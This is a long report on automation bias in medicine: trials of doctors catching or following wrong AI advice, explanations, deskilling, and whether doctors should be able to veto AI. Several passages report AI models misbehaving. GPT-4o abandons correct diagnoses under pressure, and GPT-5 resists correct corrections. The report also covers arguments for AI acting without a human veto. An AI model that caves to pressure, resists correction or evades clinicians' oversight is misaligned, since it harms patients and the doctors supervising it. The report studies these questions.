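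Studies differ widely on how often doctors catch bad AI advice. Intensive care doctors in a London simulation stopped 83% of dangerous recommendations. In another experiment, doctors made the harmful choice in almost half of the decisions where the advice pushed them towards it, and only two of the 225 doctors noticed that someone had tampered with the advice.

### Two kinds of error

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice. Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, would have made one if he had followed the sepsis protocol for his dialysis patient. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, for instance when a patient with sepsis waits for hours because the software never flagged her.

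Clinicians followed mistaken computer advice long before modern AI. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a heart tracing in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the patient received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The article also cites a study in which faulty alerts in prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

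The article also quotes an explanation from aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, who argue that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about the information they already have. If that is right, a clinician who follows bad advice often has the knowledge to catch the error but does not use it.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

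| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. It helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time in those cases. They averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The error rate comes from five people reading 12 mammograms each.

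The design probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in a clinic. Ten correct suggestions in a row taught the radiologists to trust the system, and then almost a third of the suggestions were wrong, an error rate few hospitals would tolerate for long. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, and the experiment cannot separate them.

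A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include readings without AI. Nine readers assessed 20 scans both with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false marks unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group was tiny, but as in the mammogram study, novices were swayed most by false marks.

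### When the software stays silent

The best evidence on omission comes from a study by Adnan Taib and colleagues, which Hall (2026) describes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. The researchers compared radiologists reading 60 mammograms with and without AI, and tracked their eye movements. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases. Radiologists reading without AI found 71% of these cancers, and those reading with it found 39%.

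Radiologists working alone found most of these cancers, so they had the skill to detect them, as Skitka's explanation would predict. The eye-tracking data also fit that explanation, although the difference was small. In these cases, radiologists fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times a second without it. Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less when the AI had not highlighted the right area.

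False alarms did less damage. In 14 cases where the software flagged something harmless, radiologists with AI had a median specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) of 39%, compared with 21% for those without it. Both figures are poor, but the radiologists with AI did better even though it was wrong. Perhaps radiologists who expect software to flag too much have learned to discount its marks. The radiologists in Taib's study had considerable experience with mammography, so this result does not contradict the finding that novices follow false alarms.

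Omissions are also harder to guard against. A doctor who doubts a recommendation can reject it, but when the software has flagged nothing, the doctor has to start looking unprompted. Paola Clauser, a Viennese radiologist who wrote an editorial on the study, adds that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of cases.

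Taib and colleagues' test had a much higher share of cases that the software got wrong than real screening does. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. A system can help patients overall while making its users worse at finding what it misses.

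### Errors planted in written advice

Language models give advice fluently, which might make their errors harder to spot. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group saw suggestions without errors, while the other saw suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and the physicians exposed to the mistakes scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

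The trial first appeared as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and Sánchez includes it in his review, which accepted only peer-reviewed studies as evidence. Neither the training nor the freedom to ignore ChatGPT was enough to protect these physicians from bad advice. Because the trial had no group working without AI, it shows that physicians did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not that they would have done better alone. Sánchez regards the evidence of harm from relying on AI as a signal that needs follow-up, since it comes from single studies or ones with limited designs.

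Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which researchers gave 225 physicians written cases from neurocritical care (intensive care for patients with brain injuries and similar emergencies) along with AI advice. When the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound.

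Only two of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation. Yet physicians avoided the harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions, so many must have rejected bad advice without suspecting that it had been manipulated. Rejecting a recommendation protects the current patient, but it doesn't help the next one if the doctor attributes the disagreement to ordinary differences of opinion and doesn't report it.

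Doctors can also match an AI's wrong advice by coincidence. In Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro's *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it still did so 38.8% of the time, because a hard case can mislead a person and a machine in the same way.

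The gap of 17 percentage points is the part that might be automation bias, and it was not statistically significant. The assistant also helped. Doctors who saw its suggestions included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. (The company that makes the assistant is among the authors' affiliations, and the doctors working without it could not look anything up.)

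### A simulated intensive care unit

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, got a more reassuring result in a more realistic setting. They put 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin patient, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physician first chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then displayed a recommendation, which the researchers had written themselves and presented as coming from AI. The physician could revise the doses and ask for a senior opinion. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

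Each physician reviewed six AI recommendations. Four were safe, and two called for extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones.

The paper's abstract reports a higher figure of 92% of clinicians rejecting unsafe advice, which includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. Festor and colleagues reason that a senior doctor would most likely have stopped it, which is plausible, but no senior doctor took part. The difference between 83% and 92% was not statistically significant.

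Even advice that most physicians refused seems to have affected what they prescribed. After unsafe recommendations, vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe ones. Extreme recommendations were further from the physicians' own doses, which allowed a larger shift, and the average includes physicians who accepted the advice. Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Still, a doctor who refuses a recommendation may prescribe a dose closer to it than she would have chosen without it.

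Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of the physicians looked. Physicians looked at the AI screen more when its recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe recommendations. Festor and colleagues report that they did not look back more often at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin. They apparently caught the errors by comparing the recommendation with the dose they had just chosen, not by checking the patient again.

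### Why the rates differ so much

The intensive care result most likely differs from the others because the errors there were easy to see. Festor and colleagues chose extreme doses, which they say could overestimate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. Choosing a mammogram category is a finer judgement, and radiologists got it wrong about a fifth of the time even when the suggestion was right. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that people defer to a machine more as its output gets harder to check.

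Sepsis treatment can be hard to judge when the choices are less extreme. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 228 physicians on difficult sepsis cases, for which five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Each physician handled one randomly chosen case without AI advice, and in those cases they chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time. A physician can recognise a tenfold overdose without knowing the best dose, but to catch a subtler error she needs to know roughly what the right treatment is, and these physicians often did not.

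The intensive care physicians also had more time. The researchers set no limit, and the 19 whose eyes they tracked took 5.4 minutes per patient on average, whereas Taib's radiologists looked at a mammogram for about a minute. None of these experiments varied how much time doctors had, so they cannot show how much it matters. Haste does not always make people defer to AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment on time-critical emergencies in which participants often made an initial decision while information was still coming in. They decided correctly more often with AI information and recommendations than with no support, even though the recommendations were occasionally wrong.

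Having a colleague to consult probably helped the less experienced physicians. Those with under five years in intensive care asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Across the whole group, requests rose from 40% before any advice to 57% after unsafe advice. But colleagues can also steer physicians toward the wrong decision. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the researcher playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about stopping the recommendation. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, had planned to stop an unsafe recommendation but accepted it after these attempts. In Nevada, a supervisor applied the pressure to follow the protocol, and presumably more people would give in to a superior than to a nurse whom they outrank in prescribing.

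Whether physicians decide before or after seeing the AI's recommendation may matter as much as any of this. Every physician in Festor and colleagues' simulation had committed to a dose before seeing the AI's. Sánchez recommends this order, and Liu and colleagues describe a teaching method in which trainees state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's. The safeguard is simple and its rationale is sensible, but Festor and colleagues did not compare it with showing the recommendation first.

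Physicians were also asked outright whether they would stop each recommendation, and a third of the recommendations were dangerous. On a real ward nobody asks that question each time, and a doctor who has seen hundreds of sound recommendations has less reason to expect a bad one. So 83% is probably near the upper end of what to expect there.

Doctors may not notice an AI's error even when patients do not respond as predicted. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors saw fictional patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly or only slightly sensitive to a treatment. In the first experiment, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors judged it more effective in patients with the "highly sensitive" label. In the second, the treatment had no effect, and the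 doctors made the same mistake. These results suggest that a label can distort how doctors interpret the evidence that should have corrected it, though the researchers suspect the effect is weaker in specialties where doctors constantly adjust treatment.

### Whether explanations help

Designers often have the software explain its advice so that doctors can find flaws in its reasoning. The strongest evidence that this helps comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

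| Output from GPT-4 | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. For the list, the last column counts agreement with the first diagnosis on it.)

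Step-by-step reasoning clearly made the radiologists more accurate, but they followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as without it. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. More of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Radiologists may also have accepted correct advice more readily when they could see the reasons. That would fit with another analysis in the paper, where the step-by-step format kept its advantage after adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, though this also removed the cases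 where the format had most chance to matter.

The list of possible diagnoses did worst when the AI's advice was wrong. This is surprising because doctors write such lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. The four rejected alternatives may have made the first choice look more thoroughly considered than it was.

The case against explanations is strongest when the AI's advice is unsafe, which is when clinicians most need them. The intensive care physicians saw four kinds of explanation beside each recommendation, including the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying and the data that had most influenced the advice. Nagendran and colleagues found that when the advice was unsafe, the physicians' extra attention went almost entirely to the recommendation itself. Each explanation got 94 fixations on average in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. That difference could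 be chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a real effect. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at them. This mismatch, like the Ghent physicians' sense of being in charge, is a reason to observe what doctors do as well as ask them.

AI explanations may do beginners more harm than good. In a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) found that misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation. Liu and colleagues also report that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

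Explanations are hard to rely on for catching errors because they usually come from the same system that made the error. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning was wrong every time its diagnosis was wrong, so a radiologist had to know enough to spot the flaw. Dratsch suggests other safeguards, such as displaying how confident the system is and making sure doctors feel accountable for their own decisions. A confidence score has the same weakness if the system can report high confidence in a wrong answer.

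### One justified stop in eighteen

On a ward, the benefit of stopping 83% of unsafe recommendations depends on how many recommendations are unsafe to begin with. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 2% of them are unsafe. The 2% is an assumption for illustration, and the stopping rates come from Festor and colleagues' study, which used synthetic recommendations.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
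|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Safe recommendations | 284 | 696 | 980 |
| Total | 301 | 699 | 1,000 |

The doctors stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations (83%). They also stop 284 of the 980 safe ones (29%), so only about one stop in 18 is warranted. In the simulation, where a third of the recommendations were unsafe, about 63 of 107 stops were warranted. The doctors in the example behave the same way, but a larger share of the recommendations they see are safe. If 10% were unsafe, about one stop in four would be warranted. With 2% unsafe, as in the example, half of the stops would be warranted only if doctors stopped fewer than 2% of the safe recommendations while still catching 17 of the 20 unsafe ones.

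Not all of the 284 stops were mistakes. In the study, "safe" meant only that the dose was not dangerous. Nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient with sepsis, so a physician might reasonably prefer a different dose, whether or not it would serve the patient better. The example shows that a hospital could take a 30% override rate as proof that its doctors are in control when most of the overrides reflect differences of preference. Requiring doctors to give a reason for each override, as many of the Ghent physicians wanted, might prevent some of the 284 stops, but it could also prevent some of the 17.

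Adding a senior colleague would catch perhaps one more unsafe recommendation, if the 92% figure is right. It would also take a lot of senior time, because physicians in the simulation asked for a second opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, or about 350 times per 1,000 recommendations. The AI did not cause most of these requests, since the physicians had wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice.

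The rates at which doctors stop safe and unsafe recommendations would probably also fall, because doctors who met one unsafe recommendation in 50, instead of one in three, would come to trust the system more. If both rates fell by half, one in 18 stops would still be warranted, and a hospital that tracked only that share would see no change. But about 12 of the 20 unsafe recommendations would get through instead of 3.

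## Whether overriding the AI improves care

In the example of 1,000 recommendations, doctors stopped 17 unsafe ones and 284 safe ones. Whether patients benefit depends on what the doctors order instead. Stopping a safe recommendation does almost no harm if it only replaces one reasonable dose with another. If it replaces a better treatment with a worse one, the overrides help patients overall only when stopping an unsafe recommendation prevents at least about 17 times as much harm as stopping a safe one causes. That is easy to believe for a gross overdose but may not be true for a disputed diagnosis.

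### The argument against a veto

In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, published an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA* with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. In the copy on the Khosla Ventures website, they write that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks, from taking a history to managing chronic disease. Their central claim, quoted in Medical Economics, is that having humans correct the AI's errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, maybe many, clinical workflows by 2030. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, according to Advisory Board (2026), so two of the four have a commercial interest in the question.

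The argument against letting doctors override the software assumes that the software is right more often than the doctor. When they agree, the doctor's approval changes nothing, and when only one of them is right, it is more often the software. If the doctor's judgment always prevails, decisions are therefore only as accurate as hers, and some patients die who would have lived if she had no veto.

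Doctors defer to the software in some disagreements and insist in others. A doctor who insists mainly when she is right can improve on the software even if she is less accurate on average. *Confidence-weighted integration*, a study of when this works, gives calibration as the first requirement: people should be more confident when they are right. The human and the machine also have to make different mistakes, and there is evidence that they do. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in which combining human experts with AI models gave the most accurate diagnoses. But that result comes from pooling answers, whereas a veto lets one side decide.

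So the argument needs more than a better average. It also needs doctors who cannot tell which disagreements they should win.

### Eighteen cases out of 311

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) compares doctors with MIRA, an AI agent that questions patients, orders tests, makes diagnoses and prescribes within a simulated hospital records system. On 311 emergency cases from real American hospital records, MIRA's diagnosis was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians working under the same conditions.

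These totals, together with the exact P value of the researchers' paired test, are enough to work out how the errors overlapped:

| | MIRA right | MIRA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians right | 225 | 18 |
| Physicians wrong | 48 | 20 |

Siding with whoever was right in each disagreement would have produced 291 correct diagnoses, or 94%. A physician who overruled MIRA every time they disagreed would have stayed at 78%. To do better than MIRA alone, physicians would have to keep their own diagnosis at a rate at least 2.7 times as high in the 18 cases where they were right as in the 48 where MIRA was. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, intensive care physicians stopped unsafe advice 2.9 times as often as safe advice. That ratio would be just enough here, but the unsafe advice in the simulation was crude and easy to spot.

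Ferber and colleagues did not have physicians supervise MIRA, so their study shows how much a veto could gain or lose, but not what it would do in practice. The setting also probably favoured MIRA. Another AI program played the patient, answering in text from the documented history, and the cases covered only eight diagnoses. The physicians ordered 28% of the blood tests in the original records, while MIRA ordered 51%, so the physicians may have done worse partly because they investigated so little in an unfamiliar simulation. However, MIRA ran on OpenAI models from 2024, and current ones are much stronger.

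### Doctors with a model at hand

The best-known evidence that doctors fail to use good advice is older still. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran their trial in late 2023 with GPT-4, a model now several generations out of date. They gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use ChatGPT. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored its likely diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

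Physicians with ChatGPT had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, an estimated 16 percentage points above the physicians without ChatGPT.

Many of the physicians may never have seen an answer as good as GPT-4's 92% solo result, because the researchers had refined the prompt for the solo runs while the physicians wrote their own. Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, including that physicians dismissed correct suggestions. The scoring also rewarded thorough lists of findings, which a language model produces more easily than a doctor spending nine minutes on a case. The estimate of GPT-4's advantage was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points. Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without physicians, since clinicians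 had already selected and summarised the facts of each case.

Rajpurkar's experiment with 227 radiologists, which he described at the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, gives clearer evidence that doctors can undervalue good advice. The AI read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of the radiologists on one standard measure, yet on average its help did not make them more accurate. Rajpurkar attributes this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. Its help was most useful when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. He therefore proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure.

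According to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a meta-analysis of 52 studies found that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. In the same analysis, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone, but it calls the evidence preliminary.

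These averages could improve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses 74 studies from several fields and argues that their disappointing results arose partly because the experiments paid too little attention to how people learn. The objection is fair because a doctor who never finds out whether her overrides were right cannot learn when to override. The same objection applies to many hospital wards.

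### Better diagnoses in Nairobi, but similar outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a randomised trial that tracked patient outcomes in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with three years' training provide most of the care. About half of the 103 officers had a tool that sent their notes to GPT-4o and returned a green, yellow or red signal and advice, which they were free to ignore. One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool prompted her to refer a boy whose condition she would have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

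A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations and rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often when clinical officers had the AI tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit or one that appeared after the first two weeks.

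The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts, which provide rare evidence about overrides in real care. It rated the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. At least 150 of the 232 rejections went against advice the panel considered safe and appropriate, since it rated only 82 suggestions neutral, unsafe or inappropriate. The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' responses to the alerts clinically unjustified.

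This is evidence against the idea that clinicians know when to insist on their own decisions. However, the panel worked from records, while the officers saw the patients and may have had reasons they did not write down. The trial also does not show that obeying the red alerts would have prevented treatment failures, because the researchers did not randomly require some officers to obey them.

### When the doctor steers the model

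A doctor's veto and an AI's advice are most useful as checks on each other when the doctor and the AI reach their conclusions independently. But AI advice can sway doctors, and *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) shows that doctors can also sway the advice.

In one study, eight language models in 21 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning the model did before answering, worked through 61 published diagnostic cases. Each model first worked alone, then saw the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the list came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average than when they worked alone. Some of this gain presumably came from copying. When the list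 left the right diagnosis out, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o 29.8 points less often.

The Nairobi tool also used GPT-4o to check the officers' notes. Those notes could contain the officer's own diagnosis, so the tool may sometimes have repeated an error it was meant to catch. However, the settings differed, and Agweyu and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

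Lopez and colleagues also had scripted clinicians argue with the models. GPT-4o gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one every time, but it also gave up a right diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time, so a doctor gains little from its agreement. GPT-5 with extended reasoning dropped a right diagnosis only about 6 or 7% of the time, but it accepted a correct argument against a wrong one in only about 27% of cases. This resistance to correction hardly matters with ordinary decision support, because the doctor can write her own order. If an agent acts by itself and takes corrections through conversation, however, the resistance weakens one of the four conditions of control, an effective means of intervening.

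In the three models tested, the simple precaution of telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered most or all of the lost accuracy without losing the benefit of expert input. For easily swayed models, Lopez and colleagues also recommend getting the AI's diagnosis before the doctor enters hers. Sánchez wants the doctor to commit first. Both are possible if the doctor and the model each record an answer before seeing the other's, although a busy clinic may not have time for this.

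### Whether the skill survives

To overrule software well, a doctor needs to be able to do the task without it. A Polish study published in 2025 suggests that this ability can fade. It compared the colonoscopies, or camera examinations of the bowel, that 19 endoscopists performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. Across 1,443 procedures, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, Sánchez reports.

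The study was observational, so anything else that changed over the same period could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised this concern in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in a prospective Norwegian trial. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the procedures in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

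| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, the only significant change was the inexperienced Norwegian group's improvement while using AI. The Polish decline corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below the Norwegian confidence interval for experienced endoscopists (0.76 to 1.12). The two studies therefore seem to disagree, although they counted different growths. Three of the inexperienced Norwegians performed 25 or fewer procedures after the AI was removed, so that group's final figure is uncertain. The Norwegian endoscopists presumably knew they would lose the software, and may have stayed more alert than people who expect to keep it.

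Emanuel and his co-authors cite deskilling as a reason to expect the gap between AI and physicians to widen. Deskilling could equally be a reason to schedule regular practice without AI. But if AI helps, patients treated on those days would get worse care. In Norway, inexperienced endoscopists found polyps in fewer patients when working without AI.

### What accuracy leaves out

A correct diagnosis does not determine which treatment a patient would prefer. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who co-authored the GPT-4 trial, make this point in an October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which UVA Research News describes in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient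 should accept, and that someone has to take responsibility for that choice. They write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine".

MIRA followed treatment guidelines 35 percentage points more often, on average, than the board-certified physicians did. If departures from guidelines are often wise, this gap doesn't clearly show that MIRA gave better care. But the simulated patients had no circumstances beyond the case notes for a doctor to accommodate, so more of the physicians' departures were probably lapses than in real practice.

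The point about ownership is harder to turn into a case for a veto. Parsons and Rodman say that ownership is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome. By that standard, a doctor who approves outputs without thinking does not own the decisions. They also suggest that someone who must answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs options differently. That is plausible, but it does not guarantee a better result. If vetoes led to more deaths, having someone to answer for them would be little compensation. Their argument is strongest where the choice depends on what the patient wants, and much weaker where the question is whether a scan shows a tumour.

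Another reply is that unusual patients need a human. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that AI is reliable only on common presentations, and that automating routine cases leaves clinicians with the hardest ones while their expertise fades. MIRA's eight diagnoses cannot test whether AI fails on unusual cases. Lopez and colleagues' cases are a better test because they come from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series known for diagnostic puzzles. Working alone, GPT-5 without extended reasoning included the right diagnosis in 75.5% of its attempts. This is far from failure, though some models may have seen the cases in training, and no doctors attempted them for comparison.

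Even if doctors handle rare cases better than the AI, a veto helps only when the doctor recognises that a case is rare. Otherwise she will also overrule the AI on ordinary patients who seem unusual to her. Rajpurkar's division of cases doesn't require her to make that judgement, but it works only if the AI assigns low confidence to the cases that doctors handle better.

### The AMA and the case for autonomy

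In August 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for US doctors, and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework for physicians' role in the age of AI. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA expects individual tasks to change while physicians' responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of the technology, stay "remarkably stable". The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that physicians have to be in the loop and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in the emergency department.

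Not all of these responsibilities support a veto over each decision. A doctor can comfort a patient and explain a diagnosis that she had no power to change. Stewardship could mean choosing, testing and withdrawing systems, which doctors could do even if the software decided each case. Only clinical judgement requires the doctor to have a say in the decision, and the trials cast doubt on that skill. Like the Khoslas, the AMA has an interest in the answer.

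A study by Ferber and colleagues partly answers Whyte's question for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that often causes chest pain. They tested a modified MIRA on 40 constructed cases. It admitted all 20 patients who needed admission and 6 of the 20 who could have gone home. That is cautious and reasonably safe, but real patients don't arrive with a complete set of results, so someone has to examine them and do the tests.

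The *JAMA* argument depends on AI alone performing consistently better than humans alone, and the evidence for that comes largely from written cases and simulations. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution, citing medicine's long experience with quality improvement, where researchers distinguish how well staff carry out care from how patients fare. That distinction mattered in the Kenyan trial, where better diagnoses and plans did not clearly lead to fewer treatment failures. The *JAMA* argument also describes a human in the loop as one fixed arrangement, although Rajpurkar's results suggest that much depends on which cases the human sees.

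Implanted defibrillators already treat patients without a doctor's approval, and cardiologists can defend the devices' settings with trials that counted deaths. For autonomous diagnosis, the equivalent would be a trial that randomly assigned patients to a doctor alone, a doctor who can overrule the AI, or the AI alone, and then followed their health. Simulations based on the Kenyan results suggested that even a two-group trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death.

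## How clinicians supervise AI that handles many patients

A doctor who has to approve everything a system produces can handle only as many cases as she has time to review. Suppose software handles 200 prescription renewals a day and one in 200 is seriously wrong. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes nearly seven hours, and she sees about one bad renewal a day. If the software improves until only one in 1,000 is wrong, the review takes just as long, but she sees a bad renewal only about once a week. Reviewing renewals for ten times as many patients would take ten doctors.

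Long gaps between errors make supervision harder because people are poor at watching for rare events. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watch for more than 30 minutes. They argue that as AI becomes more accurate, reviewers shift from exercising clinical judgement to watching for occasional failures. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists and offers an AI coach for use between sessions.

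Clients had held 352,649 conversations with that coach. The 25,000 clinicians in the company's network could plausibly read them all. At five minutes each, that would take about 29,000 hours, or little more than an hour per clinician. But the coach would lose most of its usefulness if a clinician had to approve every reply before it was sent, because a client who writes at midnight wants an answer then.

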